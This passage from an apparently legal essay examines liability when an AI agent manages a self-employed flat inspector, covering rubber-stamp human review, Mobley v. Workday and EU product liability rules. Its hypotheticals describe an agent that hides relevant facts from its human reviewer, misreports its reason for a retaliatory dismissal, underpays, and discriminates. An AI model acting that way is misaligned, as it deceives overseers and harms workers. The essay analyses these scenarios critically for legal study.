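Suppose Marta is self-employed, the company she works for inspects flats for landlords and so counts as a platform, and her country has written the Directive into its law. The agent sends Jonas, the operations manager, a recommendation to close her account. In one month she refused nine visits, arrived late three times and sent one incomplete report.

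Jonas has sixty items to approve that hour, including refunds and invoices. He sees that the figures are correct and clicks "approve" within a minute. The agent writes Marta a polite letter in his name. Formally, a human has closed her account and given reasons on time.

To decide for himself, Jonas would have to open the record. He might find that the agent had offered four of the nine visits at half an hour's notice on the far side of the city, and that on two of the late days it had moved the appointment to an earlier time after Marta left home. He might also find that the incomplete report concerned a flat where the tenant had locked the kitchen, and Marta could send him a photograph of the locked door if he asked. He might then keep her on and change how much notice the agent must give. If he found instead that she had faked her photographs, he could close her account, and that would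 also be his own decision.

The figures were accurate in both versions, which exposes a weakness in SB 947. A human may corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the recommendation, so Jonas could confirm the nine refusals by counting them again. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) sensibly told employers that a manager would need to review evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews, but the statute only lists these as examples of other information that the reviewer may use. It does forbid the employer to use a result that the reviewer has found misleading, but this helps only if the reviewer investigates enough to discover the problem.

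The GDPR gives Marta a second argument. Under the Amsterdam court's reasoning, the decision would probably still count as automated despite Jonas's click. European data protection authorities also require review to be more than a token gesture, so the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Marta could still make this argument if the company let its own flats and fell outside the Directive.

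Approval can become a formality even when the manager is conscientious. The agent selects the facts in its summary, so Jonas may never learn about the short notice. It can also produce a fluent justification on request, which may persuade Jonas more easily than a score alone. Jonas also takes a personal risk by overriding the agent, because his superiors may blame him if Marta is late again, while nobody is likely to blame him for agreeing.

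The problem predates language models. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) cites a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon described a system that automatically generated warnings and terminations for warehouse workers without supervisors' input. Amazon replied that supervisors could override it. That power does little to protect workers if supervisors have neither the time nor a reason to use it. The difficulty at Andon Market was instead that the people who approved the dismissal had themselves prompted the recommendation.

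A court could check how long Jonas spent on the case, which records he opened and whether he spoke to Marta. His approval rate is less informative, since a manager may agree with 98% of recommendations because he is careless or because the agent is very good. The company could find out which by adding ten invented cases with obvious errors to his queue. If he approved nine of them, his review would not be catching even obvious errors reliably.

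If a real review takes Jonas forty minutes and his time costs $60 an hour, each case costs $40. SB 947's civil penalty is $500 per violation, so based on the penalty alone, an employer would save money by skipping reviews unless regulators caught more than about one violation in twelve. Courts can also order other remedies, which raises the expected cost of skipping reviews.

### Pay and social security

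These rules govern how a company reaches a decision more than what it may decide. Once Jonas has read the whole file, he may generally stop using a contractor, even for a poor reason, as long as the reason is not discriminatory or otherwise unlawful.

Most of these rules do not raise anyone's pay either. Suppose Marta earns €12 a visit, or €300 a week. If she is ill for two weeks, she loses €600, and even a perfect explanation of the agent's parameters does not replace that income. A platform could cut her fee to €9, explain the new rate clearly and still comply with every transparency rule. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* similarly argues that Convention 193 leaves the debates about pay, social protection and employment status unsettled. Some critics also fear that governments will offer such rights as a cheap substitute for employment status,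 and the Latin American statutes give that fear some basis.

Still, procedural rights can be worth a good deal of money to someone who depends on an account. If the company wrongly shut Marta out for six weeks, she would lose €1,800. A review that restored her account after two weeks would save her €1,200, and she could request it without a lawyer or a ruling on her status. As with Uruguay's duty to explain automated decisions, the company could not avoid the review by calling her a contractor.

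The objection is therefore right about what these rules omit, but the omission is a poor reason to reject them and a better reason to keep the presumption of employment alongside them, as the Directive does. The rules can also help workers prove that they are employees. For example, if Marta learns from the written notice she receives on her first day that refused visits will count against her, she could use the notice as evidence of a sanction.

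## Who pays when an AI manager breaks the law

Suppose a court finds that the property company is Marta's employer. Over the next year, its AI agent breaks the law in four ways. It credits her with 45 minutes for visits that take 55, sends her up a rotten staircase, gives the best visits to younger inspectors, and dismisses her after she complains. The company will normally have to pay for all four, though Marta has to prove different things for each. The company may find it hard to recover any of the money from the software supplier.

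### The company's own duties

Employers are usually liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, a rule known as vicarious liability. If a human supervisor carelessly drops a toolbox on Marta's foot, he has committed the wrong, but the company pays because he was doing its work. The rule fits an AI agent poorly because the agent is not a person and owes Marta no legal duty, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the company would be liable. *The HR Software Loophole* (Tippett 2026) cites a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to treat some algorithms as corporate employees under this rule.

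Marta seldom needs such a fiction, because the company itself has the duty to pay her, keep her safe, and not discriminate against her or dismiss her unlawfully. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on the safety duty in 1937, after haulage machinery crushed a miner at the end of his shift. The mine's owner had left safety to a qualified manager and argued that this met its duty. The court held that an employer remains responsible for a safe system of work, whoever it puts in charge.

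National rules vary, but the employer's liability usually looks like this:

| Breach | Basis of liability | What Marta must prove | The company's main answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid wages | Contract and wage statutes | The hours she worked and the shortfall | That it paid correctly |
| Injury | Accident insurance, or negligence | That work caused the injury; for negligence, also a lack of care | For negligence, that it took reasonable precautions |
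| Discrimination | Equality statutes | Facts that suggest unequal treatment, or a rule that disadvantages her group | Another reason, or a good justification for the rule |
| Unlawful dismissal | Dismissal statutes, where they exist | That the company dismissed her and that the statute protects her | A lawful reason and a fair procedure |

### Wages and injuries

Marta is missing ten minutes' pay for each of her 25 weekly visits, or a little over four hours' pay a week. If she works in the United States for the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, she loses about $30 a week, or about $1,510 over fifty weeks. The company owes her this money whether the agent misread the records or somebody meant to cheat her.

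Fault can still increase what the employer owes. Tippett explains that under federal wage law, workers can recover the same amount again unless the employer shows that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think its conduct was lawful. A company might be able to show this if it regularly compared the agent's records with the times on Marta's photographs, but it would struggle if it never checked.

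Small errors become expensive when software repeats them. According to Tippett, a "glitch" in a new payroll system led the grocery chain Kroger to underpay many workers. Kroger voluntarily paid $10.5 million to correct the underpayment, then another $10 million to settle a lawsuit, with half of the settlement going to legal fees. Managers may also have to pay personally. David Miklas, an employment lawyer quoted in *AI tools are putting HR leaders at personal legal risk* (Dunham, 2026), warns that federal wage law defines "employer" broadly enough to include a human-resources manager who approved unlawful timekeeping settings.

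Who pays for Marta's injury on the broken staircase depends largely on the country. In Germany and most American states, accident insurance covers her treatment and part of her lost earnings without any proof of fault, so nobody has to decide whether the agent should have known about the stairs. In exchange, she generally cannot sue her employer for negligence.

In Britain, Marta could sue, but she would have to prove that the company took too little care. The company might argue that nobody could have foreseen that particular message, but she probably would not have to show that anyone could. A company that lets an agent send people into empty buildings can foresee that some of the buildings will be dangerous, and Marta could ask why the agent had no access to the survey that mentioned the stairs. Compulsory accident insurance often doesn't cover contractors, so she may have to prove negligence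 even in countries where an employee would not.

### Reasons and intentions when software decides

A human manager who passes over a worker because she is 58 has a reason, even if he hides it. When software makes the decision and nobody at the company thought about her age, it is less clear what the company's reason is.

One part of discrimination law avoids the difficulty by looking at effects. It is called indirect discrimination in Europe and disparate impact in the United States. A rule that looks neutral is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. On 31 December 2020, a court in Bologna applied this idea to the ranking system of the delivery platform Deliveroo. Riders with the best scores could book shifts from 11 a.m. on Mondays, while others had to wait until 3 or 5 p.m. Riders lost points if they missed a booked shift without cancelling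 at least 24 hours ahead.

The system did not record why a rider was absent, so someone who overslept lost as much as someone who was ill, caring for a sick child or on strike. Three unions sued, and the court found that treating these absences alike discriminated against riders who had a protected reason, including strikers. The court did not need to find that anyone at Deliveroo wanted to punish them. The company had made exceptions for some accidents and for failures of its own app, which showed that it could consider reasons when it chose to. The court compared the system's lack of this information to a blindfold that the platform could take off, and awarded the unions €50,000.

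An AI agent often has access to the reason for a worker's absence, as when Marta writes that she missed Friday because of chemotherapy. If the company lets the agent cut her visits anyway, it can hardly argue that its system lacked this information, and she may have a claim for direct discrimination, which means worse treatment because of a protected trait.

Direct discrimination does not always require a bad motive. In 1990 the House of Lords held that a council, though it meant to be generous, had discriminated against a man by letting people swim free from pension age, which women then reached five years earlier than men. On this reasoning, an agent that uses age to choose inspectors discriminates directly, whatever anybody intended. American law is harder for Marta because its equivalent, disparate treatment, generally requires a discriminatory motive. She would need evidence of a person's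 motive, such as messages showing that managers noticed the pattern and left the agent running.

Software can be easier to test for bias than a human manager. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, point out that an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and researchers can measure its biases under controlled conditions. The repeated runs that could show whether refusals reduced Marta's visits could also test for age bias if her age were changed to 28 in half of them.

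The test must also cover the right decisions. Human Resources Director's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* describes a study of 4 million applications in which a tool could pass an audit overall and still screen out Black and Asian candidates for specific roles. Marta's agent might likewise give older and younger inspectors the same number of visits but send the older ones to the farthest flats.

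Reasons matter more directly in dismissal law. In Britain an employer must show why it dismissed someone, and the courts look for the facts or beliefs that led it to do so. Suppose the agent acted against Marta because she complained about her pay, but told Jonas, the operations manager, only that she had refused visits. Jonas honestly believed that the refusals were the reason.

The UK Supreme Court decided a similar case about a human manager in 2019. A manager at Royal Mail had invented performance problems after an employee reported wrongdoing, and a colleague who believed the story dismissed her. The court treated the hidden reason, her report, as the employer's reason for the dismissal. It referred to a person above the employee in the hierarchy, so a company could argue that the ruling does not cover software. But the employee's problem is the same in both cases, and it would be odd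 if a company could avoid liability by replacing the deceitful manager with an AI agent that left out the same facts.

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for no reason, as long as it does not have an unlawful one. Marta would need to prove discrimination, retaliation or some other specific wrong. Showing that the agent made a foolish decision would not be enough.

### An agent that exceeded its instructions

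The company cannot defend a wage claim by showing that it told the agent to obey the law, pay everyone correctly and keep people away from dangerous buildings, because it owes the wages whatever the agent's instructions were. Those instructions don't help much against a discrimination claim in the European Union either, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 1990 that a country which compensates victims through civil liability may not make them prove the employer's fault.

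The instruction matters more in a negligence claim, where it is evidence of care. It is fairly weak evidence, though, because a language model can lose track of a rule, as Luna did with its attendance policy at Andon Market. Blocking every visit to a building with an open safety report would be better, because the block would still apply if the agent lost track of the instruction.

Under British equality law, an employer can escape liability for an employee's discrimination by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The statute gives this defence for things an employee did, and the agent is not an employee. Read literally, the statute would have given the company a better defence if a human manager, rather than the agent, had chosen the younger inspectors.

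Some American states have restricted the use of AI as a legal defence. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars people and companies that build, adapt or use AI from blaming the system in their defence, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

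### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through software made by Workday, and every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. American discrimination laws cover employers and their agents, which in law means those who act on their behalf. Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring.

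In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue on this theory. During the argument, she asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday answered that the employer, which knew nothing, would not be liable. Tippett notes that if the statute didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination. The judge thought the agency theory existed to close this gap.

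In May 2025 the judge provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective age discrimination claim, a step with a "low bar" (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In June 2026 she allowed more claims to proceed, some under California law and one that the software penalises signs of disability, such as gaps in employment (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

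More than 15,000 people had joined the group by 10 November, when Workday asked the judge to break it up. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. Workday says that employers make the decisions and that most of the group have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, and it doesn't show whether those results were more frequent at employers using the feature. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

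Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends the theory against a newer objection. The federal agency that enforces these statutes withdrew its guidance on AI in 2025, and courts no longer have to defer to such agencies' readings of unclear laws. Chang replies that the theory never depended on the guidance. Congress did not define "agent", so courts should use the word's ordinary common-law meaning. Under that meaning, the employer must have some control over its agent. Chang argues that it does, because it can reconfigure the software, override it or end the contract.

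Chang seems right about the guidance, but the argument about control may count too many vendors as agents, since almost any customer can end a contract. The other part of Chang's test is more useful. It treats a vendor as an agent if its product effectively makes the decision, and only as a toolmaker if it supplies something like a spreadsheet. If recruiters almost never override a recommendation, the vendor has in effect decided. Chang also cites a 2025 California regulation that defines "agent" in similar terms. The agreement between judge, regulator and plaintiffs is weaker evidence than Chang suggests, because the regulation and the current complaint both came after the judge's order.

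A vendor that sold the property company a ready-made AI manager that chose and dropped inspectors would fit the theory well. The theory is harder to apply to the developer of the underlying model. Chang excludes developers who publish a model for anyone to run, because the employer has delegated nothing to them. A developer that runs the model on its own servers has a customer, but it may not know that the customer uses the model to manage people. Providing a general-purpose service is a weak basis for calling that developer the employer's agent.

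### Recovering the money from a vendor

Mobley's theory concerns discrimination, and wage claims against vendors have mostly failed. Tippett finds that American courts rarely treat software companies as joint employers, because these companies do not hire, dismiss or supervise the workers. Vendors that also act as the staff's formal employer, as some payroll firms do, are an exception.

An employer that has compensated its workers for a violation will usually want the vendor to share the cost. In 1981 the US Supreme Court refused to let an airline recover part of a discrimination award from a union, reasoning that Congress had passed the discrimination statutes to protect employees from employers. Appeal courts have since applied the same reasoning to wage law. In one case the government sued seven companies over the same workers' pay. Six settled, apparently without paying anything, and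 the seventh had to pay the whole amount.

The employer can still sue for breach of contract, but software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to the price of the software, and courts routinely enforce the limit. If the property company pays $20,000 for its agent and loses a $1 million wage case, it could recover at most 2% of the loss under such a clause. Suing for negligence instead seldom works. *AI at Work* (Das Acevedo, 2026) explains that American courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, particularly when the loss arises from a contract.

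In 2021, a cyberattack on UKG, a maker of timekeeping software, cut thousands of employers off from their records of hours for six weeks. Some employers based pay on old payslips or guessed the hours, and their workers sued them for unpaid wages. UKG settled with affected workers for $5 million, which covered costs such as bank fees but no wages. Almost all attempts to make it pay for the wage losses have failed.

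Chang is more optimistic about contracts. Chang argues that the law should place liability on whoever decides, and that vendors and employers can then reallocate it through indemnities, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses. But Tippett's cases suggest that the stronger party mostly uses the contract to avoid paying. A large retailer may negotiate a real indemnity, while a company with forty inspectors will probably accept the standard terms. Marta never signed those terms, so if the vendor is directly liable to her as the employer's agent, it cannot rely on them against her.

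### The EU's new product liability rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, gives European workers another way to seek compensation from the developer. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on sale or into use after that date, so an older agent may remain under the previous rules.

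Marta could use it for her broken leg. She would have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her fall. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or the causal link, as long as she shows that what it presumes is likely. The claim could add to what accident insurance pays, since German insurance, for example, pays nothing for pain and suffering.

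A bad order would not always mean the product was defective. People can expect a product sold as a site manager not to send someone up a condemned staircase, but they cannot expect as much from a general chatbot that the company connected to its calendar. In the chatbot case, the company may be the manufacturer, because the Directive's definition includes those who develop a product for their own use. The model's developer could also be liable if the model was a defective component.

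The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It also covers lost earnings that result from an injury, but not unpaid wages. According to its preamble, discrimination and purely financial loss are not enough by themselves to support a claim. The Directive therefore helps with only one of Marta's four claims, unless the dismissal made her ill. The property company cannot use it to recover its own losses, because only natural persons can claim. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

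### One payer or several

One argument for making the deployer pay for everything is that Marta knows who her employer is and can sue that one company without having to learn which part of the software failed. The deployer also decides whether to use an agent at all, what it may do and how many people check it, and it keeps the savings. If developers had to pay for every underpaid hour, careless deployers would have less reason to check their own payroll.

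The case for sharing liability depends on who can prevent the harm cheaply. Suppose a timekeeping error in a vendor's agent costs each of 1,000 customers $2,000 in back pay. Finding the error would cost any one customer $5,000, so none of them looks for it. The vendor could fix it for everyone for $100,000 and prevent $2 million in losses, but it has little reason to if its contracts protect it from liability. This is Tippett's main worry about human-resources software, and it applies more strongly to AI agents because a deployer cannot inspect or repair the model it rents. Another reason to share liability is that some deployers will be unable to pay.

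Both arguments can be right, because they concern different stages. Marta should be able to claim the full amount from her employer, and the employer should then be able to recover a fair share from a vendor whose design caused the breach. Tippett proposes that American courts allow employers' claims against vendors in wage and discrimination cases and strike down liability limits more readily. Das Acevedo likes that this needs no new statute, though the Supreme Court would have to reconsider its 1981 decision.

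A right to recover would matter in cases like Kroger's, where one error affects thousands of people, but it would do little for a single claim of $1,510, which would not cover the expert's fee. Developers of general-purpose models might respond by forbidding customers to use the models to manage staff. Some customers would do it anyway, and the developer would then argue that they had misused the product. The right would therefore need to cover misuse that the developer could easily foresee.
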